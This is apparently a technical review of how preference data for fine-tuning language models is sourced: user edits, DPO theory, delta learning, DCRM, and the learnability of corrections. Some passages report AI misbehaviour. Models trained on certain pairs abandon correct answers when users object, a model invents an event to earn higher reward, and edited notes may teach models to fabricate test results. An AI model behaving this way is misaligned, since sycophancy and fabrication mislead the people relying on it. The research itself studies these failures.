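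When training Llama 3 to write code, Meta at first kept only answers that a judge model gave full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many hard prompts. Meta then revised answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. It used these answers for supervised fine-tuning, not as preference pairs, but a minimum score for chosen answers can drop hard prompts from a self-ranked dataset in the same way.

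### A theory of learning from users' edits

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) works out when users' edits should improve a model. The context $x$ is the user's request and any surrounding material. The reference model writes a draft $y$, and the user turns it into $y'$, which is the same as $y$ if the user changes nothing. An unknown distribution $q(y'\mid x,y)$ describes how users edit, and $c(x,y)$ is the expected edit distance between $y$ and $y'$. The developer trains on a log of past edits and then deploys the model for a limited number of rounds, trying to keep the total edit distance low.

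A developer can use each logged edit in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the edited text $y'$, without using the draft $y$. Preference training uses both as a corrected pair, with $y'$ as chosen and $y$ as rejected. The developer can also fit a second model to predict the edit distance for any draft, then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to write drafts with a low predicted distance. Supervised fine-tuning works best if the edited text is close to ideal, whereas preference training only requires it to be better than the draft.

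Using DPO here takes some justification. Its theory usually assumes two independent samples from the reference model, but the user wrote $y'$ by changing $y$. Misra and colleagues therefore make an assumption about users that they call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

The model $\pi^*$ minimizes expected cost plus the usual KL penalty, so $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(-c(x,y)/\beta)$. If $\pi^*$ gives $y'$ four times the probability of $y$, users must be four times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to change $y'$ into $y$.

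The Bradley-Terry model follows in a few steps. The same two texts can enter the log in either order: the model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the reverse. The probability that $y'$ is the preferred version is the share of the first case:

$$P(y'\succ y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,q(y'\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,q(y'\mid y)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,q(y\mid y')}.$$

(The context $x$ is left out for brevity.) Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives $1/(1+R)$, where $R$ is the second term of the denominator divided by the first. The balance equation replaces the ratio of the two $q$ terms with a ratio of $\pi^*$ terms. The reference probabilities then cancel, and $R$ becomes $\exp((c(y')-c(y))/\beta)$. Hence

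$$P(y'\succ y)=\sigma\!\Big(\frac{c(y)-c(y')}{\beta}\Big),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with $-c/\beta$ as the reward. If the expected costs are 0.5 for $y$ and 0.3 for $y'$, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $y'$ is the edited version in about 88% of the cases where the two texts meet.

The paper's version of the last line mistakenly omits the division by $\beta$. With the division restored, DPO recovers $\pi^*$ when the coefficient in its loss is 1. A smaller coefficient gives a model that favors low cost more strongly than $\pi^*$ does.

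A second assumption is that users have a probability of at least $\gamma_{\min}$ (unrelated to the weight $\gamma$ above) of turning any draft into the best answer. Together, the assumptions imply that editing shrinks the total variation distance between the distribution of answers and $\pi^*$ to at most $1-\gamma_{\min}$ times its previous value. This distance runs from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions that never overlap. With $\gamma_{\min}=0.3$, a distance of 0.8 falls to 0.56 or less.

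Misra and colleagues then bound how far each method can fall short of $\pi^*$:

- **Supervision** leaves an error that extra data cannot remove. It is larger when the reference model starts far from $\pi^*$ and when users improve drafts only a little.
- **Preference training** has no such floor, but the logged pairs must cover the answers that other candidate models would give. The number of pairs it needs also contains the factor $1/\sigma'(-V)^2$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$ and $V$ limits the size of the implicit rewards. With $V=10$ this factor is about 500 million, so the bound is a poor guide to how many pairs a developer should collect.
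- **Learning the cost** does not rely on the balance equation. It works best when the cost is simple to predict and the reference model does not give good answers too rarely.

Since no method is best in every case, the researchers tried two combinations. The early ensemble adds the supervised loss to the DPO loss. The late ensemble trains models separately and chooses among them during deployment. At round $t$, it picks the model with the lowest average cost so far minus $\alpha\sqrt{\log t/N}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has used that model and $\alpha$ is a constant. The subtraction favors models with few trials, so a model with one unlucky result can still be tried again.

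### Tests with simulated users

In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct drafted emails and summaries, and Qwen3-32B simulated a user with a hidden list of preferences, such as brevity or second-person narration, that depended on the kind of source text. A strong user applied the whole list, and a weak user applied only some of it each time. The training logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. At test time a strong user edited 200 drafts, and Misra and colleagues averaged the results over three runs. The table shows word-level edits per word of the draft, so lower is better. The last column gives each method's largest gap from the best method in any setting.

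| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Supervision | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

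The results for supervised training fit the theory fairly well. On summaries, it helped a great deal when the training user was strong but hardly at all when the user was weak. DPO did best on emails, but on summaries with a strong user it was worse than no training. Both DPO and the early ensemble tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut off every method's output where it began to repeat.

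The supervised term may have contributed to the early ensemble's striking results on summaries by keeping the edited answers probable while DPO made the drafts less probable. Meta added a similar term when training Llama 3, partly to stop chosen answers from becoming less likely. The late ensemble was not the best method in any setting, and its largest gap was practically the same as the early ensemble's. Its advantage was slightly larger, 0.09 against 0.10, when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played the user at test time.

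These experiments did not include reinforcement learning from the cost, which was hard to implement, or self-ranked pairs. The untrained model's summaries also needed nearly one edit per word, so the results are better evidence about extensive rewriting than about small corrections.

### Where real users may differ

The balance equation can hold for lazy users, provided they are equally lazy about an edit and its reverse. But deleting a paragraph takes a second, while writing one may take ten minutes, so users who like a long and a short version equally will still turn the long one into the short one more often. Under the equation, this counts as a preference for short answers. Misra and colleagues give a small example in which their assumptions hold, but its imaginary user picks the final text with the same probabilities whatever the draft was, unlike someone who keeps most of a draft.

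Edit distance is also a doubtful measure of quality. Correcting a wrong dose in a medical note may change one word, while rephrasing a harmless sentence may change ten. A false statement that the user doesn't notice adds nothing to the edit distance.

Misra and colleagues plausibly expect edits to be reasonably good because users have a stake in the result, but a good edit can still be a bad training example. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical encounters in which a model drafted a note from the conversation and a clinician edited it. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained additions that the model's inputs did not support. Such an addition can be accurate, since the clinician may have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague. But a model trained to write it without that information may learn to invent test results. In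 the theory's terms, the edit depends on something missing from $x$.

Clinicians also differ over bullet points, abbreviations and the order of problems. Pooled edits can therefore train a model toward conflicting styles, even if each clinician is consistent. These difficulties didn't arise with the simulated users, because they worked from a fixed list of preferences and had no private facts to add. Jeong and colleagues propose sorting real edits before training and undoing those that reflect personal taste or that the model's inputs don't support.

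## The views that make the source secondary

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that it matters who wrote the two answers in a pair. Other researchers treat authorship as a proxy for something more basic, such as the quality of the chosen answer, the gap between the two answers, or how much training the model has already had. If they are right, a developer could measure that factor directly and take pairs from whichever source is cheapest.

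### The quality of the chosen answer

The case for chosen quality comes mainly from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which works out what a model would learn from a dataset if DPO drove the loss to its minimum. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws from these distributions, the result is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\Big(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

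An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. When the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, the terms for the rejected answers and the reference model cancel, and the trained model reproduces the chosen answers. The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve.

The formula doesn't imply such a limit at the small values of $\beta$ that developers use. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the right one makes up 60% of the chosen answers, 40% of the rejected answers and 50% of the reference model's answers. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained model would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Real training stops well short of this minimum, but the formula allows a model to be right much more often than its chosen answers are.

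When the chosen answers stay fixed and the model keeps sampling new rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ becomes close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. This happens because a model's gradients of log-probability average to zero over its own samples, so the pushes against the rejected answers nearly cancel. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods reached 37.6% and 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Corrected pairs also use the model's own answers as the rejected ones, but developers usually collect these answers only once, so the pushes stop canceling as training changes the model. That may be why DPO and supervised training gave such different results in the experiments by Misra and colleagues on users' edits.

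The main experiments started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. A reward model sorted five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into best, high, medium, low and worst. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, changing the chosen answer from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answer was always the chosen one, changing the rejected answer from high to worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

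In the first of these comparisons, improving the chosen answers also widened the gap in reward score between chosen and rejected answers, so a further test kept the chosen answers the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points. Improving the chosen answers while the gap stayed near 3.5 added 8.7 points. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than the gap, at least on a benchmark where a judge model compares chat answers.

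The tests of on-policy data fit the paper's conclusion less well. When the chosen answers were good, mixing in 10% of data with the model's own answers as the rejected ones raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen answers were poor, the gain was only 1.9 points, which the paper takes to mean that on-policy data cannot make up for bad chosen answers. That seems right, but the 4.9-point gain is larger than any from making the rejected answers worse, so the source of the rejected answers did matter.

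A result from mathematics is harder to reconcile with this view. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions by the smaller Nemotron-4B. The model scored 57.26% when the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one incorrect, and 56.63% when this was reversed. The other two combinations fell in between. A correct final answer in the chosen solution therefore contributed very little, although this does not show that quality is irrelevant, because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful reasoning.

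### The gap between the answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from chosen answers that are no better than its own, and even surpass them, if those answers improve on the rejected ones in some informative way.

In the simplest test, an answer counted as better if it had more bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to write more headings rather than exactly three, and turned nearly every word into one. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and using three-heading answers for both left it at 6.1.

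The larger experiment again trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Two small models answered each prompt, and the larger model's answer was always labeled as chosen, without any judge. The baseline was the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had ranked answers from a pool of 22 models, most of them much larger. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score after DPO |
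|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

The best pair matched the original data, although the 3B model was, on average, only about as good as the model it helped to train. However, the 3B model scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 31.2 for Tülu, so Tülu could have learned some mathematics by imitation. The 1.5B model gives cleaner evidence, because it scored only 66.2 on grade-school mathematics problems, yet training on its answers raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

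In another control, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with its own answers as chosen and those of a 3B model from the same family as rejected. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The score fell to 63.2 when the labels were reversed, and to 62.7 with supervised training on its own answers. The changes are small but follow the direction of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Gains grew with the gap in quality until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but only up to roughly the level of the model being trained. This may partly reconcile the two views, since the lower tiers in the chosen-quality experiments could have been below that level. Two pairings, the 72B model over the 32B and the 72B over the 14B, did harm despite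 a positive gap. They suspect that DPO was suppressing answers that were better than Tülu's own. That risk is smaller when the rejected answer comes from the model being trained.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true vector $\theta^*$. If the teachers' vectors have equal length, preferring the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$ moves the student along $\theta_c-\theta_r$, which points partly toward $\theta^*$ even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors can still reduce the student's accuracy, but in many dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's own and seldom make them worse. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve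 the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

Real models do not differ at random, and Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make this the basis of their objection. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. If it appears in a share $p_c$ of one model's answers and $p_r$ of the other's, someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen answer with probability

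$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If 70% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected answers use bullet points, a rule that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses at random when both or neither have them, identifies the preferred answer 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs does not reduce this figure. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore lower its loss by teaching the model to use bullet points. When many models supply the answers and a judge labels them, each model's habits appear in both preferred and rejected answers and largely cancel out, unless the better models share a habit.

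In tests by Curci and colleagues, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average from data built using many models and a judge, but lost 0.1 points with data from single pairs of models. Adding more models without a judge recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained. These results conflict with one from Geng and colleagues, whose weak pairs matched the original data for the 7B model in the same family. Curci and colleagues mostly used other models to write the pairs, which may explain some of the disagreement. Their objection also applies when GPT-4-turbo rewrites every draft.

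### Delta learning in OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI adopted the idea for its open OLMo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairing answers that were no longer useful to train on by themselves with even worse ones, so that the model could learn from the contrast. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the developers of the 7B instruction-following model combined 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B's answer was preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's with 125,000 pairs of answers from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1. Another 10,000 pairs came from longer conversations.

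Blank and colleagues measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised it to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Training on only the judged pairs produced less than half the original increase. Yet the data contained no explicit examples of this behavior, and only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn.

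The likely explanation is that Qwen3-32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. This strongly supports the claim that models learn from the gap, but the gap includes every consistent difference between the two writers, whether or not the developer wants it.

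### Measuring the useful part of the gap

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, try to separate useful differences from the rest. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward score, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits between the answers, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A high value means the chosen answer is clearly better than the rejected one but otherwise similar.

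The measure correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, against 0.43 for the reward difference alone. Self-ranked pairs had the highest values on average. They also worked best for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which reached 22.4% with its own ranked answers and 15.9% with those from Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better with Gemma's ranked answers (24.6%) than with its own (22.8%). For Llama-3.2-1B, but not for LLaMA-2, the two answers in Gemma's pairs were closer in probability than those in the model's own pairs. This distance between answers may therefore explain the apparent effect of the source.

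Huang and Goyal also paired one answer from Gemma with one from Mistral-7B. Training on these pairs raised Llama-3.2-1B from 14.2% to 20.0% when a reward model chose the better answer, but lowered it to 10.3% when Gemma's answer was always preferred, as in a simple version of delta learning. Geng and colleagues had used models from the same family, whereas Gemma and Mistral differ in stylistic features such as emoji use.

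Choosing pairs by DCRM instead of by reward difference raised Llama-3.2-1B's score to 24.8% with its own answers. With answers from Gemma and Mistral, the score reached 24.5%, although part of that gain came from having more answers to choose from. Distance alone is a poor guide for choosing pairs, since LLaMA-2 reached only 14.8% when Huang and Goyal picked the most similar answers and ignored the reward difference. They did not test corrected pairs, so a high DCRM for a small edit remains a prediction.

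### The stage of training

Sun and colleagues' explanation has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, a model still needs varied outside examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it gains more from high-quality answers, usually its own.

Their quick check for choosing a source also identifies the model's stage. For each prompt, the ranker compares each of two answers by the model with each of two outside answers. If the outside answers win more often, the model is in the injection stage. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model's own answers and the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in points, after one round of DPO on each source.

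| Model | Own answers' share | Outside answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after one round on outside answers | 0.66 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The test identifies the better source in every row, though the last two models gained almost nothing from either. Zephyr is the most persuasive case because its better source changes after training. The test can also be wrong, as it was for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. With another training method, SLiC-HF, Llama-3 collapsed to 12.7% when it trained on outside answers and then on its own, even though the test had indicated that its own were better.

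It is also doubtful that the test measures a stage. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that the model always assigns higher probability to its own answers than to outside ones. Under that assumption, the test measures only which answers the ranker prefers, which is close to the chosen-quality view. They acknowledge that the same model can be in both stages at once, depending on the outside answers and the ranker. A developer who finds better outside answers can therefore move a model back to the injection stage without changing the model.

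### Blends of sources

If outside answers are higher in quality and the model's own answers are easier for it to learn from, a mixture might provide both advantages. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger model to write the first two to eight tokens of an answer, and the model being trained writes the rest. A reward model scores five such answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a preference pair.

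They tested this on Gemma-2-9B, with Qwen2.5-72B as the stronger model. The consistency weight in the table compares the probability of each token in an answer with that of a typical token sampled from the model. It is close to 1 for on-policy text.

| Source of both answers | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% |
| Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% |
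| Qwen's, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% |
| Started by Qwen, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% |

A few outside tokens brought most of the increase in reward with almost no loss of consistency. The method's lead over training on Gemma's own answers may be somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and opening length for their own method but used published settings for the other. A higher reward also doesn't always mean a better answer. In one example, the model declined to give a specific event when prompted for one. Given the opening "A few years ago", it described an event in detail and scored higher, but it may well have made the event up.

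The results here also give some support to the stage view. A lightly trained Mistral model did clearly better with pairs written entirely by Qwen2.5-72B than with its own, while Gemma and Llama-3 did better with their own.

A recent recipe uses outside models for the chosen answers and the trained model for many of the rejected ones. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how Thomson Reuters adapted open Qwen models for legal, tax and news work. To restore skills weakened by earlier training, they had a pool of open models answer each prompt, and a judge compared the answers two at a time. The answer with the most wins was chosen. The rejected answer was the trained model's own if it ranked third or lower, and otherwise the runner-up. The recipe therefore provides a strong chosen answer and lowers the probability of the trained model's own text where it did poorly.

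An earlier stage of the project, meant to change the values the model expressed, used corrections. Experts edited a model's answers, or rewrote them where the conclusions or framing needed more than a small change, and other models produced further revisions. The project therefore used different sources for different purposes. The large gain on the values benchmark came from the correction pairs together with a direct edit to the model's weights, so it does not show how much the corrections contributed.

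### What the views predict

On the chosen-quality view, the better method is whichever yields the better chosen answer. For the restaurant table, correcting the count in a clear draft should beat choosing among drafts that all miscount. But if the corrector fixes only the number in a rambling draft, the best of several correct drafts could be better. This view would support correcting the best draft available, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 3.

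Delta learning and DCRM both focus on the gap between the two answers in a pair, but they have different implications for small edits. The delta learning results suggest that a one-word correction might improve the answer too little to teach much, so a heavy rewrite or two samples far apart in quality should work better. DCRM favors the one-word correction. Suppose the correction adds 0.01 to the reward, changes one token and makes the answer 80 times less likely, a log-probability difference of about 4.4. A self-ranked pair might have a reward difference of 0.03 but differ by 400 token edits and by 30 in log-probability. With these invented figures, the correction's DCRM is about 22 times higher.

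If GPT-4-turbo could rewrite a well-trained model's drafts, the chosen-quality view would favor the rewrites. DCRM would often favor the model's own samples, because a heavy rewrite adds many differences unrelated to quality. The stage view also favors the model's own samples in principle, but its test would select the rewrites if the ranker scored them higher. Sun and colleagues did not test corrections, so applying their stages to corrections is a guess.

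The sharpest conflict is over mistakes that appear in every sample. Delta learning implies that ranking wrong answers can still help, because one may contain better reasoning or a clearer explanation than another. But ranking them would not fix the shared mistake, which a correction could do.

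## Whether a model can learn from a correction it would rarely write

Corrections are most valuable where the model almost never gets the point right. Some researchers doubt that DPO can learn from them in those cases, because the model initially assigns so little probability to the corrected text. Another concern is that when a correction is small, the original and corrected answers may be so similar that DPO lowers the probability of both.

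### The argument from near-zero probability

Yang and colleagues argue in two steps that DPO cannot learn very improbable answers. The first step concerns the KL penalty, where each answer contributes $\pi_\theta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the divergence. If the trained model gives an answer some fixed probability while the reference probability goes to zero, this term grows without limit. They conclude that such an answer can "never" be learned.

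The second step concerns the gradient factor, $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, which starts at 0.5. Yang and colleagues argue that one update multiplies the probability of an improbable chosen answer by so much that its implicit reward becomes large and the factor drops toward zero. The answer is then still far too improbable for the model to produce it.

The first step is correct in the limit, but real models are far from it. A language model gives every token some probability, and the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the token's rarity. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and scales down the alternatives in proportion. The KL divergence at that position is $0.5\ln 500+0.5\ln(0.5/0.999)$, or about 2.8. For a token that starts at one in a million, it is about 6.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalties are 0.28 and 0.62 units of reward.

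A formula from Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, shows how strong a preference it takes to overcome them. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, perfect training gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

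With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10, so a correction that starts out 1,000 times less likely than the draft becomes equally likely if two thirds of people prefer it. The required share rises to four in five for a correction that starts out a million times less likely, and to 99 in 100 for one that starts out $10^{20}$ times less likely, so the objective itself rules out very few corrections.

Actual training falls well short of this optimum. On AlpacaFarm's validation pairs, Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that a DPO-trained Zephyr-7B gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 54% of cases, after adjusting for length. Perfect training would typically have reached 98%. They also found that DPO seldom corrects pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. If improbable corrections are hard to learn, the training process is probably the reason, so the second step of the argument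 matters more.

### How quickly the gradient fades

Yang and colleagues don't calculate how fast the factor shrinks, but the calculation is short. The factor depends on how far the two log-probabilities have moved since training began, not on how low the chosen answer started. Raising one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 adds $\ln 500\approx 6.2$ to the log-probability of the answer. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward is 0.62 and the factor is 0.35. The model now writes the corrected token half the time, and the factor is still 70% of its initial value of 0.5. If the wrong token's probability has also fallen from 0.9 to 0.001, the factor is 0.21.

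The table extends this calculation to larger changes, assuming that the rejected answer's probability stays the same.

| Change in the chosen answer | Rise in log-probability | Factor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One token, from 0.001 to 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.35 |
| 2.65 such tokens (one for each corrected segment in an average *RLHF-V* answer) | 16.5 | 0.16 |
| Ten such tokens | 62 | 0.002 |
| Fresh answer of 200 tokens, from 0.5 to 0.8 per token | 94 | 0.00008 |

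The push on the fresh answer fades long before the text becomes typical of the model. By the time the factor has dropped to 0.05, a tenth of its starting value, the average token's probability has risen only from 0.5 to 0.58. Yang and colleagues are therefore right about long answers by other authors, and probably about heavy rewrites too. But their argument hardly applies to a correction with one or two surprising tokens. It would apply to a correction with ten, though in a replaced phrase the first token is often the surprising one and the rest are easier to predict.

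A rare token still receives a strong training signal. The derivative of its log-probability with respect to its logit, the score that the model turns into a probability, is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This derivative is 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001.

The model also doesn't have to reproduce a chosen answer exactly to learn from it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the likelihoods of 100 held-out pairs of drafts and revisions while training on GPT-4-turbo's revisions. The revisions became more likely relative to the drafts but were still less likely than the drafts at the end of training. The model improved anyway when trained with a suitable loss. It presumably learned something the revisions had in common, such as getting facts right, without learning to write like GPT-4-turbo.

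### A proof that leaves out the corrected token

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *RLHF-V*, report a result that looks stronger in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. Suppose the model's most likely next token is a hallucination, and one training step raises the probability of some other token $z$. They state that the step never narrows the hallucination's lead in probability over any correct token other than $z$. They conclude that a dominant hallucination stays dominant after off-policy training.

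In a corrected pair, however, the correction is $z$, the one token the result excludes, so the result doesn't show whether the correction can become more probable than the hallucination. Under the supervised loss used in the proof, it can, because each small step raises the probability of $z$.

The claim about the lead is also backwards. By the proof's own equations, the probability of a token that is not being trained changes by $-\kappa\,p_k(p_k-f)$, where $\kappa$ is the step size and $f=\sum_j p_j^2-p_z$. Suppose the model gives "2" a probability of 0.70, "three" 0.15, "3" 0.10 and everything else 0.05, and trains on "3" with $\kappa=0.1$. After one step, "2" falls to 0.681, "three" rises to 0.154 and "3" rises to 0.113, so the gap between "2" and "three" shrinks from 0.55 to 0.53. The weaker claim that the hallucinated token stays ahead of correct tokens outside the training data still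 holds for small steps.

Even this does not carry over to DPO on a small edit, because the proof doesn't include a rejected answer. The text before "3" and "2" is the same in both answers. If only the model's last layer learns, as the proof assumes, a DPO step therefore raises the logit of "3", lowers that of "2" by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Once the logit of "2" has dropped by about 1.5, "three" overtakes it as well.

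The proof also doesn't depend on where $z$ comes from. It applies equally to a token from the model's own sample, so it can't show that on-policy data work better, though the experiments by Yu, Xu and colleagues may still show this.

### What Yang and colleagues measured

Yang and colleagues designed OPA-DPO to make a model likely to write the corrections before DPO begins. LLaVA-1.5, an image model, describes pictures, and GPT-4V corrects the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible. The researchers fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 on these corrections and on reference answers from the dataset, then use the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

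They compared the models on 200 heavily revised answers. At each token position they measured the KL divergence between two models' next-token distributions, then took the average and maximum for each answer. The table gives the means of both values over the 200 answers.

| Models compared | 7B, average | 7B, largest | 13B, average | 13B, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone and the original | 0.039 | 0.396 | 0.044 | 0.421 |
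| Supervised stage and the original | 0.276 | 1.839 | 0.174 | 1.364 |
| Full method and the supervised stage | 0.025 | 0.161 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Full method and the original | 0.371 | 2.288 | 0.261 | 1.944 |

A divergence of 0.396 at one position can raise a token's probability from 0.001 to at most about 0.11, while a divergence of 2.288 can raise it to 0.43. DPO moved the model only a little from either starting point, and the supervised stage produced most of the change. DPO alone also left the average log-probability per token of the revised answers almost unchanged, while the full method clearly raised it.

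This is good evidence that DPO alone did not make heavy revisions likely, but weaker evidence for the proposed reason. A rise in the chosen answer's implicit reward can shrink the gradient factor only if the answer's log-probability rises first. In a 100-token answer, a rise large enough to cut the factor to a tenth of its starting value would add about 0.3 to the average log-probability per token, which should be visible. Since the average barely moved, either the rejected answers' log-probabilities fell enough to shrink the factor, or the learning rate was too low. The supervised stage had a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-6}$ for the DPO stage. Yang and colleagues could have tested the second possibility by running DPO alone at several higher rates.

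The result is also limited to heavily revised answers, which are the corrections that the gradient calculation predicts will cause problems. A one-word edit might have given a different result.

### When both answers become less likely

Light edits have a different problem. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one DPO step does to each answer. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Then

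$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

$C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the gradient factor, and the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. If $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and the inner product is 5, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by $-C$ and the rejected answer's by $-4C$. The gap widens by $3C$, which lowers the loss, but the chosen answer becomes less likely. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected answer's gradient is often larger than the chosen answer's, which is when both log-probabilities can fall.

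Text shared by the chosen and rejected answers makes their gradients more alike. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 observation by Pal and colleagues that DPO lowers the chosen answer's probability on datasets where the edit distance within pairs is small.

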